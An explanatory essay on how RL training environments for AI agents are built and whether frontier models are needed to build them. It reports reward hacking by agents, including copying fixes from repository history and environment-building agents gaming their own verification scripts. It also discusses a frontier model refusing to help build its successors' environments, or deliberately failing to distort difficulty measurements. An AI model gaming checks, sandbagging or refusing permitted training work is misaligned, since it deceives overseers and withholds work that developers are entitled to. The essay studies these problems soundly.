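# Does building hard training environments for AI agents require frontier-level models?

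## What a training environment is and what makes one hard

A training environment for an AI agent is a simulated workplace in which a language model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. The workplace may be a code repository, a copy of a shopping website or an office computer full of spreadsheets. A language model acts as an agent when it runs commands, edits files or clicks buttons, then uses the results to choose its next step. Developers use these environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training process adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one recent model on more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, using about 10,500 processors.

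Training on that scale needs a great many tasks, and researchers disagree about who or what can make good ones for the strongest models. Some think only a near-frontier model can, others think it takes skilled people, and others think weaker models are enough if ordinary software checks their output. A frontier model that refused to help could delay the training of its successors if nothing else could build the environments, but its refusal would matter far less if people or weaker models could.

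### The training loop

Suppose a small open-source date library has a bug that makes its count of the days between two dates one too low whenever the interval includes 29 February. A user reported the bug, and the maintainers fixed it and added two tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. A builder, meaning whoever or whatever makes training material, can use this episode almost unchanged. The environment is the repository as it was just before the fix, together with the operating system, the tools the agent may use and the rules for what its actions do. The task is the bug report, phrased as an instruction and paired with a grader. Here the grader is a script that runs the two new tests, plus the older ones in case the repair breaks something else. The maintainers' fix serves as the reference solution, a known correct answer.

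*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for such training, describes the steps. The agent receives the bug report and a sandbox, an isolated computer with the repository on it. It runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there, so nothing else carries over from the agent's sandbox. One complete run through these steps is an attempt, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, timed 3,699 attempts at repository tasks and found that one took about 15 minutes on average. Each attempt received a single score, 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

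*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and an observation function. The observation function is needed because the agent sees only part of the state, such as some terminal output but not the whole disk. The agent is a policy π(a | h), which gives the probability of each action given the history so far, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Li and colleagues count the reward function as part of the environment, but in the industry the grader more often comes with the task, since one environment can support many tasks. Barber and Denain point out in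 a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that a single mock spreadsheet program can support hundreds.

The function P distinguishes an environment from a file of worked examples. A worked example records one path to the fix, while in an environment the agent may edit the wrong file, see a new error and have to recover. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) gives this as the reason the field moved from fixed datasets to environments.

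What remains is the update. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the scores within that group. Each attempt gets an advantage, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the agent passes two of eight attempts at the date bug. The mean is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each failing one gets about −0.54. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Du and colleagues used a closely related method on 2,699 repository tasks and raised a mid-sized open model's score from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs. The training and test tasks had no repositories in common.

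### Why difficulty needs tuning

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent then learns nothing from the group, even though running it took as much computing as any other. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls these silent groups.

How often they occur depends on the pass rate p and the group size G. If the attempts are independent, which is an idealisation, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches, is therefore

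1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

At a pass rate of 2%, about six in seven groups of eight attempts are wasted. Raising the group size to 64 increases the chance of getting both passes and failures to about 73%, but takes eight times as much compute. If each attempt lasts as long as those Du and colleagues timed, one update on one task takes about 16 hours of agent time, although the attempts can run in parallel.

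The formula peaks at a pass rate of 50%. Sha and colleagues also prove that every group containing both passes and failures has the same sum of squared advantages, G − 1, regardless of the split. By that measure, difficulty changes how often a task produces a training signal but not the size of that signal. Zhang finds the same peak using the variance of a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p), and concludes that builders who simply keep the hardest tasks are using the wrong criterion.

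Developers accept tasks with pass rates well below 50%, because agents have the most to gain from tasks at the edge of their ability. The builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed mostly wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The open-source training framework described in *Orchard* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It runs eight attempts per task and keeps tasks with a pass rate above zero and no higher than 50%. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% on a task fails all eight attempts about 85% of the time, so a filter like this discards most such tasks along with the impossible ones.

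Of the two kinds of silent group, the all-fail kind is more worrying. An agent that always fails a task may have a lot to learn from it but never produces the success that would teach it, whereas an agent that always passes has little left to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats all-fail groups as the central problem.

Both kinds are common in raw collections of tasks. When Du and colleagues screened theirs with four attempts per task, the screening model failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and solved 13.4% every time. They then trained on four pools of 951 tasks each. Training on an unscreened pool brought no improvement, but training on a pool of tasks that the screening model had solved one to three times out of four did. A good pool can also become less useful during training. Over three passes through the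 same 2,699 tasks, the share of silent groups rose from 44.7% to 51.4% in one run, mainly because the agent had come to solve more of the tasks every time. In a second run, with different agent software around the same model, the share hardly changed. A developer that wants to keep training needs a supply of harder tasks or some way to adjust the ones it has. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty without changing the tasks themselves. It gives a struggling agent written hints, cuts them back as the agent improves, and removes them before deployment.

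### Three senses of "hard"

So far "hard" has meant hard for the agent. Builders also call an environment hard when it takes great effort to build, and they want its grader to be hard to cheat. In practice, an environment can be hard in one of these senses but not in another, and much of the disagreement about who can build hard environments comes from people using the word in different senses.

A task's difficulty should come from the work itself. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It separates conceptual difficulty, where the agent has to find an approach, from clerical difficulty, where the agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a bare number. Human intuition is an unreliable guide to what a model will find hard. A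 model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds but may get completely stuck on a menu-driven text program that any office worker could use. Many tasks that seemed reasonable to Bercovich for the benchmark's second edition would be too easy for the third.

A pass rate of zero does not prove that a task is hard either. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the 125 candidate tasks for the benchmark's third edition that no agent had passed without cheating. Only 78 remained candidates for real difficulty after review. In 14 the reference solution failed, in 8 the computing infrastructure accounted for most of the failures, and 4 were passable only by cheating. For the other 21 there was too little evidence that a working solution existed. All 125 would show the same 0% on a leaderboard, and the broken ones would waste attempts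 if used for training.

The effort needed to build a task is separate from how hard the task is for an agent. Bercovich once wrote a task with only a few lines of instructions, which told the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it at the login screen. The grader took far more ingenuity to write than the instructions. It searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 system files, compares a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, and looks for an image that is on the disk only if the setup scripts ran. The task never entered the official set because it was too slow to run, with the installation taking 30 to 60 minutes. Bercovich also remarks that speeding up a small program can be as hard for an agent as speeding up a large one, if the target is strict enough. Building a task like that takes little more than the program, a timer, a threshold and a test that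 the output is still right.

The remaining sense concerns the grader. Reward hacking means earning the grader's approval without doing what the task asks. For a harmless example, suppose the builder of the date library task copied the repository's whole version history, including the maintainers' fix a few versions after the one the agent received. An agent that finds and copies that fix passes every test with a correct patch. But it has diagnosed nothing, and the update will make it more likely to look for an answer key next time. A researcher described this trick to Barber and Denain in an interview, and Du and colleagues hide the repository history while the agent works. Such flaws are common. Bercovich cites an audit in which over 15% of tasks in five public benchmarks were open to cheating. Stronger models still reward hack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its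 Head Gets Dumb*, lists it among the worries about OpenAI's newest model, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

### Four jobs for a builder

Building an environment involves making the world and the task, proving that the task can be solved, measuring how difficult it is, and attacking the grader to repair it. These four jobs can be split among different builders. The Terminal-Bench records that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied contain separate runs for each kind of check: 1,605 runs of reference solutions, 21,219 ordinary attempts, 4,668 attempts in which the agent was instructed to pass by any available route, and 1,309 runs that submitted nothing, to make sure the grader would reject an empty answer. Whether the work needs a frontier-level model may depend on the job.

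Making the world and the task can take a little work or a lot. For the date bug, people did most of the work years ago, and the builder only has to package it. For a simulated office, somebody has to invent files, software and data that behave as they would in a real firm. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model developer's report, describes a pipeline that automates this. The pipeline generates a workspace and its tools, repairs the inconsistencies between them, then combines common professional tasks into harder ones. It has produced thousands of environments.

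Proving that a task is solvable takes almost no intelligence when a reference solution exists, because the builder only has to apply it and run the tests. This is an execution check, which relies on running code and not on a model's opinion. If a newly invented task has no known solution, someone has to find one, and it will probably have to be a person if no model the builder can use is able to solve the task. One way to avoid this is to break a working program and keep the original as the reference solution. However, a passing reference solution proves only that the grader accepts one correct solution, and the grader may still reject others.

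Measuring a task's difficulty requires attempts by the agent in question or a fair stand-in. A developer always has the agent it is training, so this job looks the least dependent of the four on outside help. Stand-ins save computation, and they can work. Du and colleagues screened their tasks with a different model from the one they trained. On mathematics problems, which are far simpler than agent tasks, Sha and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to choose problems for a 7-billion-parameter one. This cut silent groups early in training by 55%, with about the same final accuracy. They caution that a stand-in that ranks problems correctly may still mislead if its pass rates are on a different scale from the trained model's. In the extreme case, a stand-in that fails every task gives no way to distinguish a task the stronger agent solves half the time from one it never solves. *CalibForge*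 (2026), a system for generating command-line tasks, uses several solvers and revises each task until their results differ, or until a designated strong solver passes and a weak one fails.

A weaker builder seems most likely to fall short when attacking and repairing the grader. The grader has to withstand the agent in training, which makes a huge number of attempts and whose training reinforces anything that scores. An attacker less able than that agent may miss a flaw that the agent later finds. But the attacker can have advantages that the agent lacks, such as access to the grader's code and explicit instructions to break it. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an approach in which models of different strength attempt each task and a reviewing agent compares what they did with their scores.

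### What "frontier-level" means in December 2026

A frontier-level model is about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so the models that qualify change over time. In December 2026 they are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of Google's Gemini 4 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists release dates of 9 November for Fable 5.2, between 10 and 18 November for three Gemini 4 models, and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. The frontier models are close in capability. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 leads one composite index only at its maximum effort setting and otherwise ties with its rivals.

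All of these are closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service or its partners. Developers can download open-weight models, modify them and run them on their own machines. How far these trail closed models roughly indicates what a builder would lose by using only open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

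Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Most people who download the largest open models can't run them, because they need racks of specialised hardware, but a company that trains frontier models can.

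Most studies of environment building used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Zhang's survey, from June 2026, names o3, GPT-5 and Claude as the frontier models that builders relied on for solving tasks. On Raschka's index, no public closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September 2026, so anyone with the hardware can now run a model that outscores all the models the survey names. But the agents that need training have also advanced. In a study where GPT-5 built good tasks for a small open model, the builder was stronger than the learner. A developer training a frontier agent without a frontier model's help would have a builder weaker than the agent, three to six months behind it, and the builder's graders would still have to withstand that agent.

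## How software and computer-use environments are made

Builders make environments for software and computer work in four main ways. They mine the history of real code, insert bugs into working code, simulate a workplace, or have engineers write tasks one at a time. Each method divides the work differently among people, ordinary scripts and models, so losing access to a frontier-level model would hurt some methods more than others. Li and colleagues describe a progression in the automated methods, from building environments around existing tasks, to drawing on real-world material, to having a pipeline generate environments from scratch. The older methods remain in use, and a developer may combine several of them to train a single model.

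### Mining real code changes

The date-library bug is an example of mining. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub keep the bug report (an issue), the change that fixed it (a pull request) and often the new tests that came with the change, so the builder's main job is to get the old code running again.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), describes one public pipeline, SWE-rebench. A script starts with about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories. It keeps those that the maintainers merged, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change test files, since those tests will become the grader. The next step needs a language model because each repository has its own installation quirks. The model reads the setup files and writes a recipe that gives the Python version, the commands that install the other software the project depends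 on, and the command that runs the tests. A script then uses the recipe to build a container, a packaged, isolated system that runs the same way on any machine. It runs the tests on the old code and again with the maintainers' fix in place. A candidate is kept only if at least one test fails before the fix, every such test passes after it, and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original pull requests.

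That last step is an execution check. If the recipe is wrong, the tests will usually fail to run and the script will discard the candidate, so using a weaker model in this role should reduce the number of tasks more than their quality. The number of tasks is also large enough to matter for training. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

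*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from China's Zhipu AI, describes a more elaborate version, which produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Zhipu uses rules and a model to filter the pairs of issues and fixes, then sorts the remaining pairs into bug fixes, new features, refactoring and other work. It also adds to the instruction any requirements the agent needs to know to pass the tests. Otherwise, an agent might write working code but fail because the maintainers' tests call a function by a name that isn't in the issue. An automatic tool then works out how to install the repository, builds the environment and generates the test commands. Test programs print their results in different formats, so a model writes code to read each format. The pipeline can then identify the tests that the fix turns from failing to passing,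 and the tests that should pass both before and after the fix.

At an earlier stage of training, Zhipu used about 10 million issue-and-fix pairs as plain text, roughly a thousand for every working environment. It may never have tried to make most of them runnable, but raw material is still far more plentiful than tasks an agent can run.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a different problem. The team's pipeline splits each pull request into the buggy code, the fix and the tests, and an agent has to produce a container and a verification script that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The team found that agents sometimes met this requirement through superficial shortcuts. For instance, a script could just search for a line of text from the maintainers' fix, which would tell the two versions apart but reject every correct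 solution that used different wording. This is reward hacking at an earlier stage than usual, because the agent building the environment is gaming the check on its own work.

Running the code is a weaker safeguard when a model writes the test script than when the maintainers write the tests, because the model can tailor the script to pass the check. The Qwen team responded by adding automatic detection of verification scripts that don't really work. It also trained a model specifically to build environments, which is the subject of a companion paper, *SWE-Universe*. A separate quality-assurance agent then removes ambiguous tasks, inconsistent environments and tests that don't match the instruction.

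Mining also depends on a supply of suitable human work. Most pull requests fail the filters, and the strongest agents may already find many of those that pass easy. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct start-ups just for their private repositories. Private code presumably also has the advantage that the agent is unlikely to have seen the fix during earlier training.

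### Planting bugs in working code

A builder with a working repository and a good set of tests can create a bug instead of finding one in the repository's history. In the date library, a script could delete the line that accounts for 29 February. Existing tests would then fail, and the original line would serve as the reference solution.

In SWE-smith, another public pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe, a model installs the latest version of a repository, and the pipeline can reuse that installation for many tasks. The pipeline then plants bugs in four ways. In the first, a model introduces a subtle error into a working function. In the second, a model takes a real pull request and undoes its effect in the current code. In the third, a script, with no model, applies fixed rules such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement or removing a loop. The fourth combines several single-function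 bugs that have already passed validation into a harder task spread over several files. Whatever the method, a script runs the tests and discards any bug that doesn't make at least one fail.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes about 800,000 tasks made by planting bugs in existing code. The Qwen team began with public collections, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, whose repositories already ran in containers. Models introduced some of the bugs by rewriting code, and rule-based edits introduced others, in at least nine programming languages. The pipeline kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. The team then generated a user-style issue description for each bug and left out the test files that triggered the failure, so that the agent could not work backwards from them.

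That is about eighty times as many tasks as Zhipu's mined collection, but the count overstates the difference, because fixing two swapped branches of an "if" statement is a much smaller task than building a feature that took a maintainer a week. The generated issue can also give away the answer, because its generator may have the bug's exact location. Running the tests proves that a planted bug is real and that a fix exists, but doesn't show whether a strong agent would find the bug hard to fix. The method appeals to builders with only a weaker model because breaking code generally takes less skill than fixing it.

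Kourabi and Patel point out that a laboratory could use both methods on the same repositories, mining the history for realistic faults and then planting more in parts of the code that the history doesn't cover. They infer that frontier laboratories probably do something close to this, but the laboratories haven't told them so.

### Simulated workplaces and cloned applications

Office work has no equivalent of a public code repository that comes with tests. A company's ledgers, contracts and messages are private, and the applications that hold them often belong to someone else. A builder therefore needs software that behaves like the real product and records that could plausibly have come from a real firm.

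Much of the software consists of copies of existing websites. Environment companies have hired overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash, and they sell the copies to laboratories. Kourabi and Patel report that a website usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds to develop its ChatGPT Agent. At that price, a hundred sites cost about $2 million, and a laboratory can reuse them to train later models. Building the copies was mostly routine software engineering, and coding agents can now do much of it.

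A builder does not need to copy a program that already runs in a container. HUD, a company that makes tools for building environments, packages the program with a server that carries out the agent's commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, and returns the results. Google needs copies less than most builders do because it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets. An environment can also include several programs. In one with a chat application, a browser and a code editor, for example, a simulated colleague can message the agent halfway through a job to ask for a different feature.

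Another reason laboratories want copies of the web is to train models without access to the real internet. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a large simulated internet for its agents (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use*). It had concluded, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, that frontier models should train offline from the real internet. An agent learning to use websites then needs a substitute for every site it would otherwise visit. Models can supply some of these substitutes. In *Agent World Model*, for example, a pipeline uses models to write the code for whole environments. Li and colleagues also describe a more radical approach, in which a neural network replaces the software and predicts what the agent would see after each action.

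The records are harder to fake than the software because they have to agree with one another. In *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026), Turing, a company that sells training and test material to AI developers, describes how it built one such set. It contains more than 1,100 files from the first financial year of Cirrus Sleep, a fictional sleep-products company, including accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers, customer-support records and a year of internal chat messages. Experts wrote the company as a single economic whole, so the ledger agrees with the bank statements, the payroll matches the staff list, and the online shop's sales data match the booked revenue after documented adjustments.

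The data also includes deliberate conflicts between figures, because real companies have them. The ledger may show one number of orders and the shop's raw data another, each correct for its own purpose, and the agent has to work out which to use. Some tasks contain a planted fault that a good analyst would flag, such as a reconciliation that refers to orders missing from the shop's data. According to Weichsel, some models missed the fault and others silently "corrected" it.

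Finance and operations practitioners wrote more than 500 tasks about Cirrus Sleep, along with reference answers and scoring rubrics. Software agents are used only after that, when a group of model judges checks each task for about a dozen kinds of flaw, such as an instruction that doesn't match the files or a rubric that is too vague. Human experts can dispute the findings, and Turing has someone rule on each dispute instead of averaging the opinions. The judges have confidently reported defects that weren't real because they could take in only so much text at once, and the experts have occasionally written answers that failed their own rubrics.

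Turing tested six leading models on 40 of these tasks, giving each model one attempt per task. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100, and on five tasks no model reached 25. Those scores suggest that people can still write office tasks that strong models struggle with. But a zero could mean that the model produced no readable file, and a single attempt gives little information about a model's pass rate. OpenAI has also released stronger models since the test. Turing sells this material, so it benefits if the material looks difficult.

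*The Atlantic* reported on Cirrus Sleep and the wider trade on 2 December 2026. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a radio station's summary of that report, adds that the invented employees have salaries, personal lives and office disputes. They also suffer from burnout and rarely take time off, though the company promotes rest. Companies hire former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants to write such material. One simulated lawsuit concerns a death in an assisted-living facility and includes more than 100 documents, among them Medicaid records, internal correspondence and a death certificate.

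This resembles the division of labour that Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026. Software engineers built the environment, while contractors from the relevant profession designed the tasks, wrote the expected solutions and decided how to score them. People also wrote most rubrics, although a few companies had begun using models to write them. Investors continue to fund the field. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the start-up Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs for agents, with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among its backers.

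Instead of inventing a company, a builder can use the records of a real one. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) introduces CompanyBench, a test and training set that draws on five years of a real financial-technology company's operations. Real records contain mess that an author might never think to invent. The advantages of invented records are that no model can have seen them before and that the builder can produce more. Weichsel writes that Cirrus Sleep can be extended by whole financial years, with downturns and changes of leadership. There is no settled way to measure how much realism is lost by inventing records. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done little to measure how faithfully it represents the real thing.

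### Tasks written one at a time

In the most labour-intensive approach, one engineer builds each task. Mechanize, a San Francisco company of about 35 people, makes software environments this way and sells them to leading AI laboratories, but trains no models itself. In an account for job applicants, Mechanize compares each task to a take-home test that gives a coding agent enough time to work out a complex solution. The engineer thinks of the idea, builds the grader and checks the quality, and typically spends about a week on each task.

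Almost anything an engineer struggles to get a coding agent to do could become a task, but the company finds it more efficient to design tasks around specific weaknesses in current models. A good task is difficult in several ways at once. The agent might have to question a simulated colleague at length to track down a subtle display fault, or solve a complicated design problem while following the repository's existing conventions. New employees usually make tasks too easy because they underestimate what agents can do over a long series of attempts with quick feedback. The company advises making the original idea ten times harder.

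Engineers write little of the code themselves. Mechanize considers human typing too slow, so engineers direct coding agents to implement features, write tests and analyse the records of other agents' attempts. Engineers contribute by giving good instructions and judging the results. According to Mechanize's *How we interview software engineers*, the company looks for people who notice when a solution works only by accident, can fix subtle failures that agents leave unresolved, and can explain what made a problem difficult. It gives less weight to quick technical recall than it used to.

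Most graders combine ordinary tests with a rubric that a model applies, and engineers choose the mix to suit the task. Tests give the same result every time, but they require the instruction to spell out many details. For example, a test that calls a certain web address will fail if the agent picked a different one. A model with a rubric can accept many designs, but it may give the same work different scores.

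The first version of a grader is rarely good enough. It may be inconsistent or unfair, miss part of the work, or give the wrong verdict. Finding an idea and writing the first grader is usually easier than repairing the grader, which takes most of the week. Repairs have to happen one round at a time, because each round must wait for a strong agent to make another long attempt. An engineer may begin a second task while waiting.

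The engineer must also explain why frontier models fail. To make sure that the fault lies with the agent and not with the task, the engineer samples many attempts and reads the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. For example, Mechanize counts a failure as genuine if the agent made an important design decision that it should have raised with a colleague, or wrote English text directly into the pages of an application that supports several languages. It rejects a failure if the grader required a particular parameter name that the agent could not have known. In another faulty task, the agent was told to push its work to the main branch. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero.

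A person had to read the transcript to see that the agent had done something reasonable with an ambiguous instruction. Mechanize values reading comprehension for this reason, along with the ability to predict how a model will interpret an instruction and where it will take a shortcut. A reviewer gives feedback on every task. The engineers Epoch AI interviewed across the industry also found it hard to scale quality assessment and to manage a growing number of task builders.

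This route is expensive. Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for its engineers, so if an engineer builds one task a week, each task costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone. The company justifies this kind of spending by arguing that cheap tasks waste computing power.

Mechanize's account is also a recruitment document, and it contains no figures on how many faults survive the process or how much the tasks improve a model. The practical details are more persuasive, and some of them reflect poorly on the company's product. Mechanize acknowledges that it already automates part of the process and expects to automate more. It also expects tasks to become so complex that each one will need a team of engineers instead of one.

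### What laboratories disclose about model builders

Zhipu has gone beyond mining and disclosed two pipelines in which models do nearly all the work of building command-line tasks. *GLM-5* describes the steps. In one pipeline, a model brainstorms many new ideas from real software and terminal tasks, and a construction agent turns each idea into an instruction, a container and a set of tests. Another agent then revises these against human-written rubrics, which cover whether the container builds reliably, whether the tests match the instruction and whether an agent could exploit a shortcut. The pipeline has produced thousands of environments, and more than 90% of the containers build correctly, though that is a much easier standard to meet than having a correct grader.

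The other pipeline starts from web pages about code. A classifier discards the poor ones, and a coding agent turns each remaining page into a complete task. The same agent runs a validation script on the task and revises it until the script passes, with no second agent or person involved. The Qwen team's experience with shortcuts suggests this could be a problem, because an agent that can keep revising its work until the script passes has the same opportunity to cheat as an agent in training.

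*GLM-5* doesn't identify the models that build these environments, but it names some that helped select its mathematics and science problems. Zhipu wanted problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that a stronger model could. To show that such problems had solutions, it used models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both closed, frontier-level products of American rivals. These were reasoning problems, not agent environments, but newly invented agent tasks can also need proof that they are solvable.

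*MiMo-V2.6* also describes an automated pipeline for office work. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes using models both to build environments and to review them. Neither it nor *GLM-5* gives an error rate for the finished graders in its account of how the tasks were made. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewing agents catch or whether a weaker reviewer would have caught as much.

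Writing from outside the leading American laboratories in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected them to be mining code automatically, much as SWE-rebench does, but thought they still relied mainly on people for rubrics. They believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, and that OpenAI was building its own team to produce human data and so depend less on suppliers. Models are still involved when laboratories buy tasks from people. A task from Mechanize, for example, combines an engineer's judgement with code written mostly by coding agents, and Mechanize doesn't specify which agents its engineers use.

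## The case that frontier models are needed

Frontier models already write much of the code in new environments, which makes them convenient but doesn't show that they are necessary. The argument that developers need them starts with how quickly good tasks stop being useful.

### Why the target moves

A task teaches an agent only while the agent sometimes fails it. One of Epoch AI's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70% and replacing it with harder ones. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, reports that an environment loses value as models improve. Vendors therefore try to sell each one to as many customers as possible while it is still valuable. Scale's catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, advertises tasks that the best current models still fail, but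 such tasks become harder to supply with each major model release.

Models also fail for different reasons as they improve. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) found that weaker models struggled to use tools and plan, while stronger ones mostly failed when they had to infer something the instructions left out. Even the best models failed about 40% of the tasks. A builder who knows only weaker models may write tasks that test tool use the agent in training has already mastered.

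According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. METR, which makes these measurements, found that Claude Mythos Preview was near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. If open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimates, the best open-weight builder can handle tasks roughly half as long as those a frontier agent can.

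Builders have no theory that predicts which tasks will be hard or useful. Li and colleagues describe environment construction as largely empirical, with little systematic understanding of which environments develop which abilities. Builders must rely on trial and intuition, and intuition about frontier models comes from using them. One researcher told Epoch AI that a very heavy user of Claude Code can be better than an AI researcher at identifying where the frontier is.

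Models misjudge difficulty too. *AutoGym*, a paper from Amazon (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), reports that when a model writes a task in a single pass, the difficulty is mostly in the convoluted wording, and models of similar ability solve the task anyway. A weaker model working this way would presumably find it even harder to write tasks that challenge a stronger agent. However, when the builder planned the solution and the distractions before creating the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built tasks that the stronger Opus 4.6 often failed.

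### Long tasks and clever agents

The second part of the case concerns the size of the environments. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize (2025) compared training in the environments of the time to learning software engineering without internet access, virtual machines or more than two collaborators. They thought such simple environments had made sense until agents became capable of something closer to a real job. Scale now sells tasks that each take 50 to 100 tool calls, and one of Epoch AI's interviewees put the price of a good copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000.

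Every file in a simulated company has to agree with the others, as the 1,100 files of Cirrus Sleep do. People writing these files one at a time may not finish before agents are good enough to find the environment easy. A model works faster, but building a consistent world is itself a long task, and a model that loses track of the accounts halfway through will write many files that contradict each other. On this argument, the builder needs the same ability to complete long tasks that the environment is meant to train.

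Grading also gets harder as tasks grow. Erdil and colleagues write that it is easy to run an existing set of tests but much harder to judge whether code is maintainable or whether the agent has made an early decision that will be difficult to reverse. Graders already need many rounds of repair, and if the attacker in those rounds is weaker than the agent that will train on the task, nobody knows how many flaws remain.

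### Subject, attacker and co-author

The case conflates three uses of a frontier model. A developer can have the model attempt a task to measure how hard it is, look for ways to cheat the grader, or help make the environment.

Keeping tasks at the right difficulty as the agent improves is mostly a problem of measurement, and the model in training can always be tested. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a generator that receives an existing task and the agent's estimated pass rate on it. The generator makes easy tasks more complex, turns hard ones into intermediate steps, and produces variations on those already at the right level. Noronha and colleagues' system adjusts difficulty by skill instead of by task. It lowers the difficulty for any skill where the agent succeeds less than 30% of the time and raises it where the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time.

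None of this requires the agent's agreement. If the agent refuses a task, the grader scores the refusal as a failure, and as long as some other attempts pass, training makes refusal less likely. Deliberate failure would be a bigger problem, because the developer would tune the difficulty to a false measurement of the agent's ability. A person or another model would still have to separate the hard tasks from the broken ones.

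The agent also attacks graders without anyone asking it to. The developer can search its attempts for cheating and repair the graders afterwards, but by then the agent may have learned to cheat. To find the flaws beforehand, the developer needs an attacker that will try to break the grader when asked. A frontier model can refuse, which would leave the job to a person or a weaker model.

Using a model to help build training environments depends most of all on the model's cooperation. In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, cooperated by designing a visual counting environment from scratch and using it to train a model with 2 billion parameters, whose accuracy on the task rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. Codex was far stronger than the model it trained, so the result provides little evidence about whether a frontier agent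 needs an equally strong environment builder.

### If the model declines, or helps badly

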